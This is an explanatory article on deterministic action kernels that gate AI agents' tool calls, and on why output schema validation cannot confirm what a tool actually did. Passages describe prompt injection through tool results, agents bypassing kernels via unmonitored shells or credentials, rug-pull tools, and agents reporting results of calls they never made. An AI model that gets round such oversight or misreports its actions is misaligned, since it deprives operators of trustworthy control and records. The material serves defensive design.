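# Checking a tool's output against a schema and checking what the tool did, in kernels that execute AI agents' actions

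## How an action kernel handles a tool call

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a task and a set of tools for working on it. A tool is a software function with a name and arguments, such as one that reads a file, queries a database or sends an email. The model only produces text, so it can't run a function. It writes a request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. Other software runs the function and adds the returned data to the text that the model reads before it writes its next output. The model then either requests another call or gives its answer. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) traces this loop to ReAct, a 2023 design that production agents have since extended with parallel calls.

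In many designs, a deterministic program sits between the model and the tools. Every tool call passes through this program, which admits or refuses the call, runs it and records it. "Deterministic" means that the same request under the same rules always gets the same verdict, however persuasive the text in the model's context is. *Action kernel* is a convenient name for such a program, though not an established one. Agent OS Kernel, a Python library, is billed as "a security boundary for LLM agents". Guerin and Guerin call KAIJU an executive kernel. *From Craft to Kernel* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Arbiter-K, a "symbolic kernel"; *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent operating system; and *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) presents a mediation layer for business software. These systems differ considerably in scope, but all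 of them sit between the model and the tools.

A kernel in that position can also inspect the data that a tool returns. The simplest inspection is schema validation, which checks only whether the result matches an output schema, a machine-readable declaration of the fields the result must have and their types. A result can therefore pass even if the tool did the wrong thing or did nothing.

### A refund, stage by stage

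Suppose an online shop runs a support agent with a tool called `refund_order`. A customer reports a damaged item, and the model proposes a call to `refund_order` with order `A-1042` and amount `40.00`. If all goes well, the tool returns something like this:

```
{ "refund_id": "R-77", "order_id": "A-1042",
  "amount": 40.00, "status": "completed" }
```

The output schema requires these four fields and allows three values for `status`: `completed`, `pending` or `failed`.

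The model's proposal is only text and has not yet changed anything outside the agent. Some designs restrict what the model can propose. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes an architecture in which the model picks from a finite list of action types and a trusted adapter translates the chosen action into the actual tool call, so the model never writes a raw call to a privileged tool.

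Next the kernel checks the arguments, and kernels vary widely in how much they check. The source code in Agent OS Kernel's *API Reference* tests only that the request names an action and a target. Sohail and Haider's layer checks for every required field, then runs the same validation function that the business application uses on forms that people fill in.

The kernel then checks whether policy allows the agent to make the call. Agent OS Kernel reads an allow-list from a file. Each rule specifies an action type and a pattern of permitted targets, and may also fix the values of particular parameters. If no rule matches, the kernel refuses the call. Parameters are tested only for equality, so a rule could permit refunds of exactly 40.00 but not any refund up to 50.00. Wen and colleagues want the kernel to enforce upper limits, and give the example of a payment tool that no model output can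 push past a preset ceiling.

If policy allows the call, the kernel looks up the code registered for `refund_order` and runs it. The tool contacts the shop's payment processor, which may or may not move the money. Any change the call makes in the world happens at this step. When the tool returns, a kernel that has an output schema checks the result against it, for example that `amount` is a number and `status` is one of the three permitted words.

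Finally, the kernel writes a record and returns the result to the model. Agent OS Kernel logs the time, action, target, status, any error message and the duration. It doesn't log the parameters or the returned data, so its entry for this call would show a successful refund action on `A-1042` without the amount. According to the library's documentation, every decision produces one record, and the code does this for every call that runs to its end. But the kernel writes the entry only after the tool has finished, so if it crashed during a refund, the money could be moved without any record.

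Designers disagree about how much detail the model should get when a kernel refuses a call. In KAIJU the model sees only a generic failure, because Guerin and Guerin worry that a manipulated model would use detailed refusals to probe the policy for gaps. Sohail and Haider return typed errors that, for instance, list the missing fields, and report that this feedback helped their model reach correct outcomes in fewer turns.

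### The reference monitor

The design is much older than language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed the US Air Force's wish to let people with different security clearances share one computer. The threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run his own programs. Keeping outsiders out would not stop him, so the defence had to be in whatever controlled the execution of his programs.

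Anderson's answer was the reference monitor: a mechanism that compares every reference a program makes to data, to devices or to other programs with a list of the types of reference authorised for that user. One can picture the list as a matrix, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

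- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the monitor, the monitor's verdicts are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson gave GCOS III, an operating system of the time, as an example of failure. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but it suspended that check while most of the operating system was running, including when it handled input and output for a user, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to analyse completely, and a number of penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

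An action kernel is a reference monitor that treats the language model as the untrusted program. The check has to stay outside the model because a web page or tool result can contain hidden instructions that steer the model (prompt injection). As Zou and colleagues point out, an injection that takes control of the model also takes control of any security check in the model's context.

Agent OS Kernel makes a single function the only code path that executes tools. This is the right structure for the old requirement of constant invocation, but it works only as long as the agent has no other way to act. Zou and colleagues warn about leftover credentials and direct connections to tools. If the support agent also has an unmonitored shell and the payment processor's access key, it can issue refunds without calling `refund_order`. They also object to governance software that shares a process with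 the agent it governs, because the boundary between the two is then hard to audit. The systems differ most on the requirement to be small. The central function of Agent OS Kernel is a few dozen lines long, while the Arbiter-K prototype has 28,914 lines of Python, and Zou and colleagues say they do not claim a small trusted base.

Even a kernel that met all three requirements perfectly would guarantee only that no forbidden call ever runs. Anderson's monitor checks attempts at access, on the assumption that the hardware and physical components work properly. Bhattarai and Vu explicitly state the equivalent limit for agents. Their theorem covers only authorisation, and a user with permission to send email can still send a harmful one. In the shop example, a perfect reference monitor establishes that the agent was allowed to refund 40.00 on order `A-1042`. Finding out whether the customer got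 the money requires a different kind of check.

### Request, result and state

In this example, the request *a* is `refund_order` with its two arguments, and the tool result *r* is the data that comes back to the kernel. The state of the world is *S* before the call and *S'* after it, and the call's effect is the change from *S* to *S'*. For the refund, the relevant parts of the state are the shop's orders, the processor's list of refunds and the customer's balance.

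Schema validation is a function of *r* alone:

*V*(*r*) = pass or fail.

The execution semantics of the call, meaning what it amounts to when someone runs it, is a relation over all four items:

*E*(*S*, *a*, *r*, *S'*),

which holds when *r* and *S'* are together an acceptable outcome of running *a* in *S*. It is a relation and not a function because several outcomes can be acceptable. The processor may choose any fresh refund number, and it may legitimately answer `pending`.

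For the shop, *E* might consist of these conditions. If *r* has status `completed`, then *S'* contains exactly one refund that is not in *S*, that refund has the number given in *r* and is for 40.00 on order `A-1042`, and the customer's balance has risen by that amount. If the status is `pending`, the processor has accepted one such refund but the balance has not changed yet. If the status is `failed`, there is no new refund. In every case, `order_id` and `amount` in *r* match those in *a*, and other customers' orders are unchanged.

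Suppose the same request runs twice from the same starting state, and the tool returns exactly the result printed above both times. The processor made the refund in the first run and did nothing in the second, so *E* holds only for the first. *V* must give both runs the same verdict, because its only input is *r*, which is identical in both. A stricter schema, such as one that requires refund numbers to start with "R-" or amounts to have two decimals, would still pass both runs or fail both. Any test that distinguishes them needs evidence beyond the contents of *r*.

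The two runs can differ because a call has two channels. The response channel carries the tool's report of the action to the kernel and then to the model, and schema validation checks only this channel. The effect channel carries the action's effect on the world, in this case from the tool to the payment processor to the customer's account. One piece of code usually feeds both channels, so they usually agree, but nothing guarantees it. For example, a connection can drop just after the processor moves the money, so that the agent receives an error even though the customer has received 40.00.

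### What published kernels check

The five systems named at the start put most of their machinery in front of the call.

| System | Before the tool runs | After the tool returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent OS Kernel | Non-empty action and target; allow-list | No check of the returned data |
| KAIJU (Guerin and Guerin) | Permitted tool, impact ceiling, external clearance | A language model judges the results |
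| Arbiter-K (Wen and colleagues) | Input schema, policies, tracking of untrusted data | Output schema; extra verification for critical operations |
| AgentKernel (Zou and colleagues) | Rules, optional model review, operating-system limits that last through the call | Comparison of recorded calls with the agent's plan |
| Bounded Autonomy Layer (Sohail and Haider) | Permission, required fields, domain validation, human approval where needed | Optional hook |

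Agent OS Kernel passes the tool's return value straight to the caller and counts a call as failed only if the tool's code raises an exception. So if `refund_order` returns a well-formed result whose `status` field is `failed`, the kernel logs the call as OK.

KAIJU's gate distinguishes more finely between requests. Each tool's author declares its impact (0 for reading, 1 for writing, 2 for deleting), and whoever triggers the task sets a ceiling. If `refund_order` counts as a write, a routine scheduled job running at ceiling 0 can't use it, but a human operator at ceiling 1 can, provided that the tool is on the permitted list and an external authorisation server approves. After execution, the system relies much less on deterministic checks, and Guerin and Guerin describe no such check of a result in their account of the gate. Instead, a language model reads the evidence gathered so far and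 decides whether to continue, stop or plan again, based mainly on whether the evidence answers the user's query. A missing field causes an immediate error only when a later step needs that field as input, so a missing `refund_id` triggers no such error if no later step uses it.

Arbiter-K is the only one of the five whose published description includes an output schema for every result. The kernel validates each result before it finalises the "state transition", which seems to mean the kernel's own record of the agent's progress, since the tool has already run by then. Wen and colleagues also say that critical tool calls need verification after execution, and their instruction set includes a VERIFY instruction for checks against "verifiable sources of truth", which is similar to testing *E*. In the part of the design they work out most fully, however, VERIFY runs before a risky call and clears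 suspect data for use in it. Their main experiment also concerns what happens before a call runs. They replayed 1,914 unsafe cases up to the dangerous step and recorded whether the system blocked it. On OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, Arbiter-K blocked 92.95%, compared with 6.17% for the framework's own policy. These figures don't measure whether the permitted calls did what they should.

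AgentKernel has a dedicated stage after execution that compares the agent's stated plan with a trace of every call, including its parameters, timing and result. Zou and colleagues designed it to find missing, extra or reordered steps, and especially actions that the model claims to have taken but that are not in the trace. They describe this as detection, not prevention. It would expose a support agent that told the customer "I've refunded you" without calling the tool. But if the agent called the tool and it returned `completed` without refunding anything, the check would miss the failure because the trace would match the plan.

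Sohail and Haider wrap each business operation in a "typed action contract". Each contract contains an input schema, a permission rule, a validation function, the code to execute, and templates for reporting success or error to the user. It lists no output schema. The only stage after execution is a hook where the application's developers may add their own logic.

In their experiment, the full system completed 23 tasks across 25 trials in one deployed application, with no unsafe execution. With the layer's permission filtering, validation and confirmation steps switched off, it completed 17, and in two trials it changed the wrong record. The application's own checks let both errors through because the user had permission for the action and the request was structurally valid. The sample is small, and the comparison is with a disabled version of the same system. To classify the outcomes, the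 experimental protocol called for inspecting the database after each trial and comparing it with an expected outcome fixed in advance, but the six runtime stages include no such inspection.

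## How output schema validation works and what it catches

Output schemas are usually written in JSON Schema. JSON is the text format of the refund result shown earlier, and a JSON Schema is also written in JSON and describes which results are acceptable. *Understanding JSON Schema* (Droettboom, 2023) explains that a schema is data and cannot contain arbitrary code. A separate program, the validator, checks a result against the schema and accepts or rejects it.

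### A schema for the refund tool

For `refund_order`, the schema could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "refund_id": { "type": "string" },
    "order_id":  { "type": "string" },
    "amount":    { "type": "number", "minimum": 0 },
    "status":    { "enum": ["completed", "pending", "failed"] }
  },
  "required": ["refund_id", "order_id", "amount", "status"],
  "additionalProperties": false
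}
```

Words such as `type` and `enum` are keywords, and most keywords specify one test. The first line requires an object, meaning a set of named fields. `properties` attaches a smaller schema to each field, `required` lists the fields that must be present, and `additionalProperties: false` makes the validator reject any fifth field. The validator accepts a result only if it passes every test.

Suppose the tool returns these results on four different occasions:

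| Result | Verdict | Deciding keyword |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No `refund_id`; the other three fields are correct | Rejected | `required` |
| `amount` is `"40.00"`, in quotation marks | Rejected | `type`, because the value is a string |
| `status` is `"refunded"` | Rejected | `enum`, because the word is not on the list |
| `R-77`, `A-1042`, `40.00`, `completed` | Accepted | None |

A schema permits whatever it doesn't exclude. *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2022) defines the tests for 2020-12, the current published version of JSON Schema. A schema with no `required` line requires no fields, so the empty object `{}` would pass. `minimum` applies only to numbers, so if the schema's author forgot `"type": "number"`, the strings `"40.00"` and `"forty"` would both pass. String patterns can match anywhere in a string unless the schema's author anchors them. If the shop gave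 `refund_id` the pattern `R-[0-9]+`, meaning "R-" followed by digits, then `ERROR-500` would pass because it contains `R-500`.

### What the language can and cannot express

JSON Schema also has keywords for the length of strings, the size of lists and the uniqueness of their items. Conditionals make the tests on one field depend on another. If the shop adds an optional `failure_reason` to the list of properties, these lines make it compulsory whenever a refund fails:

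```
"if":   { "properties": { "status": { "const": "failed" } } },
"then": { "required": ["failure_reason"] }
```

Schemas mostly cannot compare one value with another. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026) gives the example of a meeting invitation that may not have an end time without a start time. One keyword expresses that rule, but no standard keyword can require the end to come after the start. Most keywords check only one place in the data, which is also why validation is fast. Droettboom therefore expects any validation tool for a complicated format to have two phases, one for structure and one for meaning, with the second written in a general-purpose programming language.

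A fixed schema also can't require `order_id` to match the order in the request, because the validator doesn't receive the request. A kernel could enforce the match by writing a new schema for each call, with `const` set to `A-1042`, but it would then be using schema syntax to check the result against the request.

A schema also cannot look anything up. Dusseault and colleagues specify that a keyword must accept or reject a value based only on the schema and the value itself. A schema therefore cannot test whether refund `R-77` exists in the processor's records. It also cannot test whether a timestamp is less than an hour old, because the same value would pass now and fail tomorrow. Dusseault and colleagues allow that a separate scheme could query outside sources, but they put it outside the scope of the language. Their text is a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, and they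 warn implementers not to adopt it yet. The project that maintains the language, JSON Schema (2026), describes the draft as little more than an edit of 2020-12.

By default, validators don't enforce the `format` keyword, as in `"format": "date-time"` or `"format": "email"`. Wright and colleagues require implementations to leave the check off unless someone turns it on, and even then an implementation may accept every value. With default settings, a `processed_at` field with the format `date-time` can therefore contain the string `"yesterday"`. Validators may also support a stricter mode, in which they must either check all the defined formats or refuse to process the schema. This mode covers only syntax, and Wright and colleagues say that nobody should expect a validator to send an email or connect to an address to see whether it exists. The 2026 draft keeps the same default.

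### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic proposed in 2024, is a standard interface between agents and tools. A server offers tools and runs them, and a client inside the agent's application requests the list of tools and sends the calls. An action kernel that uses MCP tools sits on the client side.

The protocol added output schemas in its June 2025 version. *Tools `inputSchema` & `outputSchema` Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12* (McBride and Hungerford, 2026) reports that the top level of an output schema had to describe an object and could contain only `type`, `properties` and `required`. Read strictly, this rule excluded the last line of the refund schema and the conditional. Tools also couldn't return a plain list as structured data, so developers wrapped lists in objects, which FastMCP, a popular Python library, did automatically. McBride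 and Hungerford cite a bug in which a schema that didn't fit the restriction broke every tool on its server.

The version of 28 July 2026 adopted their proposal, so output schemas may now use any keyword of JSON Schema 2020-12, and structured results may be any JSON value (Model Context Protocol 2026, changelog). Output schemas remain optional under *Tools*, a part of the Model Context Protocol specification. A server that declares one must return structured results that conform to it, and clients should validate those results. In internet standards, "should" is a strong recommendation, so a client that never validates anything can still comply. McBride and Hungerford's proposal is stricter, requiring implementations to validate all outputs against declared schemas.

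An MCP result has two fields for data. The output schema applies to the JSON value in `structuredContent`, but not to the text, images and other material in `content`.

Servers also have two ways of reporting failure. If the request itself is faulty, for example because it names an unknown tool, the server returns a protocol error instead of a tool result. If the tool fails, the server returns a tool result with `isError` set to true and an explanation, so that the model can correct its arguments and try again. The server won't set `isError` for a failure it doesn't detect. If the processor declines a refund, the server might return either a result with `isError` set to true or an ordinary result whose `status` is `failed`, so a kernel has to check both fields.

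Tool definitions may also include annotations, which are optional hints, such as that a tool only reads data or that repeating a call is harmless. The protocol requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The server's author writes them, and the protocol does not check them against the tool's behaviour. If a client skipped its confirmation prompt for every tool marked read-only, a malicious server could avoid the prompt for `refund_order` by marking it read-only.

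The same caution applies to output schemas, since the server's author writes those too. A server that declares an empty schema, `{}`, conforms to it no matter what it returns.

### Who runs the check

A library inside the tool's own server is often the first program to validate a result. Model Context Protocol's *Structured Output*, the guide to MCP's official Python library, explains that the developer writes an ordinary function and declares its return type. The library derives the output schema from that declaration and validates every return value before it leaves the server. In the guide's example, a weather tool's schema requires temperature, humidity and conditions, but the outside service that supplies the data has stopped sending humidity. The call fails, and the client receives an error that identifies only the tool, while the name of the missing field goes into the server's log.

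The developer can turn the check off with one argument. The library also silently skips the check if the function returns an object whose class has no type declarations. In that case it publishes no schema, and the model receives a string such as `<server.Station object at 0x7f539d75b230>`.

A schema derived from types can also be weaker than its author intended. In the guide's weather tool, humidity is a number with the description "Relative humidity, 0 to 1", and validators don't enforce descriptions. The specification's weather example gives humidity as a percentage and returns 65. That result would pass the guide's schema. Adding `"maximum": 1` to the humidity field would make the schema reject it.

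Some client libraries validate as well. pantanurag555 (2025), a contributor to MCP's Java library, proposed that the client store each tool's output schema and check incoming results against it; the Java server library already had such a check. Server and client checks can also conflict. In the TypeScript library, the server skips validation when a result reports an error, but the client did not. As the contributor bokelley pointed out in *fix(client): skip outputSchema validation when result is an error*, when a tool returns structured details of an error, the client reports that they don't match the schema, and the calling program never sees the original error. For the refund, the agent would learn that the result had the wrong shape but not that the processor had declined the payment.

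Of the kernels described earlier, only Arbiter-K's design includes this check. If neither the client nor the kernel validates the output, only the tool's own server can. The server's check can still catch honest mistakes, such as the missing humidity, but the kernel can't tell whether the check took place, because a result that skipped validation looks just like one that passed. A compromised server can skip the check, and so can a server built without a library that does it automatically. Even well-resourced developers can break the rule. *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, a post on Apple's developer forum, reports that Apple's programming environment declared an output schema for its window-listing tool and then returned no structured content. A check outside the server can expose this kind of fault.

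A client can also validate a tool's structured data but show the model text that doesn't match it. According to *What MCP clients actually do with tool results*, a survey of client software, ten clients passed only the text in `content` to the model, four preferred the structured data, and four passed on both. The specification recommends that the text repeat the structured data for compatibility with older clients, but doesn't require it. In one of its examples, the structured data is a list of users and the text is a sentence about them. If a client forwards only the text, `structuredContent` could pass validation with `"status": "failed"` while the model reads "Refund completed". A kernel can prevent this mismatch by discarding the server's text and generating its own from the validated data.

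### How many servers declare an output schema

Most tools have no output schema for a validator to check against. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected the tool definitions of 100 servers, selected from GitHub largely by popularity. All 1,856 tools had an input schema, which the protocol requires, but only 234 (about 13%) had an output schema. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey of the source code of 22 popular servers, found a similar pattern in what servers send. Eight returned JSON only as text, and ten returned only prose or other formatted text.

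Old software doesn't seem to be the explanation. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) tried to start 400 locally installable servers drawn at random from the protocol's official registry. Of the 195 that worked, 192 accepted the June 2025 version of the protocol, which already had output schemas.

It isn't clear whether 13% is too high or too low for servers in general. About 41% of the tools in Afsar's random draw had annotations, compared with about 18% in Shi and colleagues' sample of popular servers, although one might expect popular servers to have fuller definitions than obscure ones. The two samples also differ in how the researchers chose and reached the servers, so popularity may not explain the gap.

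No one seems to have published a rate at which results violate their declared schemas. Afsar found no malformed schemas in 2,766 tool definitions, but that finding doesn't cover the tools' results. Testing results requires calling the tools, and many popular servers require authorisation, which Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* names as the most obvious obstacle to its own survey. Tools with effects, for which a violation would matter most, are even harder to test. Afsar deliberately called none of them, and sampling the results of `refund_order` would require issuing refunds or getting access to a test system.

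### Benefits and costs

Validating output against a schema takes few resources and needs no network connection, credentials or second language model. It is also deterministic, like the kernel itself. If the server's library derives the schema from the code, the developer has almost no work to do to write it.

Output schema validation is good at catching interface drift, where one side of a connection changes and the other doesn't. Examples include the missing humidity field and a payment processor that renames `completed` to `refunded`, which an `enum` check catches on the first call. However, MCP servers may change their tool definitions while in use, and if a server changes its results and its schema together, the new results will pass the new schema. To notice changes like this, a kernel has to keep a copy of the schema from when someone reviewed the tool.

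The check also catches error pages returned as results. If the payment processor is down, an intermediate web server may return a page headed "Service unavailable", and a tool that doesn't check the response may pass it on as its result. The page is a string and the schema requires an object, so the kernel can reject it before it reaches the model.

A tight schema also leaves less room for prompt injection. `status` must be one of three words, and the closed object doesn't allow an extra `note` field with hidden instructions. But `refund_id` and `order_id` are open strings in the schema above, so either could contain a whole paragraph. The anchored pattern `^R-[0-9]{1,10}$` would prevent this for `refund_id`. A similar pattern wouldn't work for the main field of a tool that returns emails or web pages, because that field has to allow arbitrary text.

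A closed object also makes the validator reject harmless additions. If the shop adds a `currency` field to its results, every refund result fails validation until someone updates the schema. The fuller schema language that MCP allowed in 2026 brings other risks when the schema comes from an untrusted source. A schema can refer to another schema at a web address, and McBride and Hungerford warn that a validator that fetched it automatically could be steered into requesting internal addresses on its own network. They therefore forbid automatic fetching. They also recommend limiting schema depth or validation time, because a hostile schema can be very slow to evaluate.

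For tools with effects, the greatest danger is what happens after the validator rejects an output. The Python library reports a mismatch as a failed call, which is sensible for a weather reading because the data is unusable and requesting it again does no harm. With `refund_order`, the money may already have moved before the validator finds that `refund_id` is missing. If the kernel reports to the model that the refund failed, the model may well try again, and the customer is refunded twice, for a total of 80.00. A more accurate message would be that the call ran, that its result is unreadable, and that nobody should repeat it before checking whether the refund exists.

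## What can be wrong in a result that passes its schema

The refund result shown earlier, with number `R-77`, order `A-1042`, amount `40.00` and status `completed`, passes its schema whether or not it is correct. At least six different failures can produce exactly this result.

### Six failures behind one result

| What happened | State after the call | Broken relation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The processor made no refund | No new refund | *r* describes a refund that is not in *S'* |
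| The processor refunded the wrong order | `R-77` is for order `A-1024` | The order in *S'* differs from the order in *a* and *r* |
| Only part of the money moved | `R-77` is for 25.00 | The amount in *S'* differs from the amount in *a* and *r* |
| The processor made the refund twice | `R-77` and `R-78`, each for 40.00 | *S'* has two more refunds than *S*, and *E* allows one |
| The tool also changed the customer's address | One correct refund and a different address | Something differs between *S* and *S'* that should have stayed the same |
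| The tool read the status from stale data | `R-77` has failed | *r* describes a state earlier than *S'* |

If the processor made no refund, picked the wrong order or moved only 25.00, the result is false. A tool can return a false result even if nobody wrote it to deceive. An easy way to write `refund_order` is to copy `order_id` and `amount` from the request into the result and take only the refund number from the processor. Those two fields then match the request whatever the processor did. If the customer paid 15.00 of the price with a voucher and the processor refunds only the 25.00 paid by card, the result still gives the amount as 40.00. A tool left connected to the processor's test system could also return a plausible refund number without moving any money.

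After a double refund, by contrast, every field in the result is true. Refund `R-77` exists, is for 40.00 on order `A-1042`, and is complete. The tool also issued a second refund, `R-78`, perhaps because it resent its request after a timeout, but the schema describes a single refund and has no field for another.

The result can also be entirely true when the tool has changed the customer's address. This could happen if the tool updates the balance by saving its own copy of the whole customer record, and that copy has an old address. The conditions given earlier for *E* would miss this failure because they cover other customers' orders but not this customer's address. *E* needs a broader frame condition (a statement of what a call must leave unchanged). Such a condition is hard to write in full because a tool with database access can change far more than its author would think to list.

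Stale data produces a result that used to be true. Suppose the processor completes the refund, but the bank sends the money back because the customer's account is closed. The processor changes the status to `failed`, but the tool reads a cached copy that still contains `completed`.

The tool returns the same *r* in all six cases, but each needs a different repair. Repeating the call helps only if no refund exists. After the partial refund, the shop still owes the customer 15.00, and after the double refund, it has paid 40.00 too much. If the refund went to the wrong order, someone has to reverse it and refund the right one. If the bank returned the money, the shop needs a different account to pay into. If the tool overwrote the address, someone should restore it and leave the refund alone.

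### A correct tool and a wrong call

*E* compares the outcome with the request that ran, so it can hold even when the request was wrong. Suppose the model misreads the customer's complaint and requests a refund on `A-1024`. The tool refunds that order and reports the refund accurately. The tool has made no mistake, but *a* does not match the complaint.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how much damage a wrong argument does. The agents worked on tasks with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. Before an agent's first tool call ran, the test software replaced one argument with a wrong value that the tool's input schema allowed. For example, it changed London to Manchester, moved a date by 180 days, or replaced one patient's identifier with another's. The tool ran the altered call, and the agent received the result and continued. The error was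 in the call and not in the tool, so an agent that had asked about London received a correct weather report for Manchester.

Gurram also tested a rule-based monitor with three layers. The first makes the agent abstain from answering at the second validation or tool error. The second only logs words that express uncertainty, and the third makes the agent abstain if its answer contains a number that no tool returned. The first layer fired in 3.2% of 374 runs with schema-valid injected errors (about 12 runs) and in 3.5% of runs on the same tasks without the injection (about 13), so there was no sign that it detected the injected errors.

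The layer checks for invalid calls and error messages, and it failed because the altered calls ran normally and produced no extra errors. It doesn't validate results against an output schema, but doing so would hardly have helped, since a forecast for Manchester has the same fields as one for London. The third layer has the same weakness, because if an agent asked about London reports Manchester's temperature, that number does appear in a tool result.

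The effect on the agents' answers is more informative than this outcome, which follows almost directly from how the monitor works. Gurram compared runs of the same task by the same model with and without the altered argument, in 1,085 pairs across seven models. The share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% without the alteration to 74.5% with it. In the 376 pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and no call failed validation, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This second comparison is only descriptive, because it selects runs by what happened after the alteration. Agents rarely recovered, and in 157 of the 286 pairs where only the altered run was wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument.

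Gurram could measure this because the tools were simulators. For most tasks, a program could recompute the correct result and compare it with the executed arguments, the final state and the values in the agent's answer. Checks of the answer alone missed most of the damage. Three language models compared each answer with a short description of the task and put the increase in errors at 2.5 percentage points instead of 22.0. A text-matching rule even found fewer errors in the altered runs than in the unaltered ones, because an answer about the wrong city can still contain words from the task description. The finding doesn't carry over directly to KAIJU, where a language model judges the evidence the tools returned, but a well-formed report about the wrong city could easily look convincing there too.

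The size of the effect may not carry over to current agents either. The seven models include GPT-3.5-Turbo and o3-mini, which are old, and all seven ran in a single harness (the software that runs the agent loop) that didn't show them the tools' parameter schemas. Two models were barely affected because wrong arguments often never reached a tool, not because the models noticed the errors. Gemini-2.0-Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, and GPT-4o-mini often wrote calls that failed validation.

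Some agents reported results from tools they had never called. By Gurram's rule-based count, this happened in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. This was largely because the harness accepted a final answer written in the same output as a tool call and ended the run before executing the call. An output schema cannot catch this because there is no result to validate, but AgentKernel's check for claimed actions missing from the trace would.

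To catch wrong arguments, Gurram suggests comparing the executed call with details in the user's query, such as the city or patient it names. In a replay, a check of this kind separated altered runs from clean ones, but the setup partly guaranteed that result, so Gurram presents the check only as a direction for further work.

### Tools that do not match their descriptions

A model chooses a tool by its description and can't see the code. If the description is wrong, the model can make a sensible request, get a true result and still cause something nobody wanted. Suppose the description of `refund_order` says that a supervisor will approve each refund, but the code contacts the processor immediately. The result looks the same whether or not a supervisor approved the refund. The fault is a mismatch between the description and the execution semantics that the code implements.

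Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, define this kind of mismatch formally. Write Φ for what a tool does and Ψ for its effects on its environment. A tool is inconsistent if

Φ(description) ≠ Φ(code), or Ψ(code) ⊄ Ψ(description).

The first condition covers a tool that does more or less than described, or something different. It also covers descriptions too vague to specify any function, such as "process local files". The second condition covers undeclared effects: changes to stored data or settings, heavy use of resources, and sending sensitive data elsewhere. A tool may have fewer effects than it declares, but not more.

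The study includes real examples:

- A tool's description promised that the user would have to approve each order before it went to the MAX exchange. The code submitted orders directly.
- A tool that supposedly gave local weather forecasts looked up exchange rates.
- A tool for saving generated code to a file also changed the file's permissions.
- A tool that supposedly converted PDF files locally uploaded them to an outside service.
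- A tool that supposedly repeated a message also returned a secret key from the server's environment.

An output schema is unlikely to catch most of these. The secret key is part of a string, and a schema that requires a string will accept it. The upload and the permission change happen in the effect channel and can occur without changing the result. They resemble the overwritten address in the refund example, except that the tool does the same thing on every call and its developer may well have intended it. The exchange-rate tool is the most likely to fail validation, but only if someone wrote an output schema for weather. A schema derived from the code would describe exchange rates, so the result would pass.

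To find out how common such mismatches are, Shi, Zhang and colleagues collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. Of these, 17,030 had a usable description and code to compare it with. Their detector, DCIChecker, flagged 1,907 tools, which is 11.2% of those it could compare and 9.93% of the whole collection. Of the servers, 35% had at least one flagged tool, and 183 accounted for 60% of the cases. About three quarters of the cases were mismatches in function, most often a description that claimed more than the code could do. The rest were undeclared effects.

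DCIChecker gathers the code behind a tool, including the helper functions it calls, and asks a language model to compare it with the tool's description. In a sample of real tools, the model found 47% of the known mismatches when asked only whether the code and description were consistent. It found all of them when asked only whether the two were inconsistent, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. DCIChecker therefore asks both questions and uses a third prompt to settle disagreements.

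The researchers checked DCIChecker by hand on 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had passed. They found 8 false alarms and 5 missed mismatches, and report a recall of 97.46%, the share of the sample's mismatches that DCIChecker found. This somewhat overstates its recall on the full collection, where flagged tools are much rarer than in the sample, half of which was flagged. DCIChecker passed about 15,100 tools. If it was wrong about 5 in every 200 of them, it missed nearly 400 mismatches, and the true share of compared tools with a mismatch is closer to 13% than to 11%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five observed misses, but it suggests that the published rate is, if anything, too low.

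Many of these mismatches probably involve no attacker. Shi, Zhang and colleagues point to code that changes while its description stays the same, incomplete documentation, and descriptions of features that developers hoped to add. In a deliberate version, known as a rug pull, a server changes what a tool does after the user has consented to it. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of MCP servers reachable over the internet, notes that the work that formalised this attack did not measure how often it happens. If the server changes only its code, a kernel that compares the current description and schema with a saved copy of the reviewed ones will find no difference.

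*Exposed by Design* also points out that analysing source code can't reveal behaviour that appears only when a deployed server is running. DCIChecker has this limitation because it reads code without executing it. A published repository can be consistent while the server an agent connects to runs different code.

### Text written by outsiders

An accurate result can still be dangerous to the agent that reads it. Suppose the support agent has a second tool that fetches a customer's message. The schema requires a string, the tool returns exactly what the customer wrote, and both *V* and *E* are satisfied. But the message may contain a prompt injection. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a tool is both something an agent needs permission to use and a possible source of untrusted content.

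Here, the text influences the agent's next action in a way that its author has no authority to. The customer's message is good evidence of what the customer wants, but it can't show that a supervisor has approved a refund. If the model copies a claim of approval from the message, which passed an output schema, into its next call, that call can still pass its input schema.

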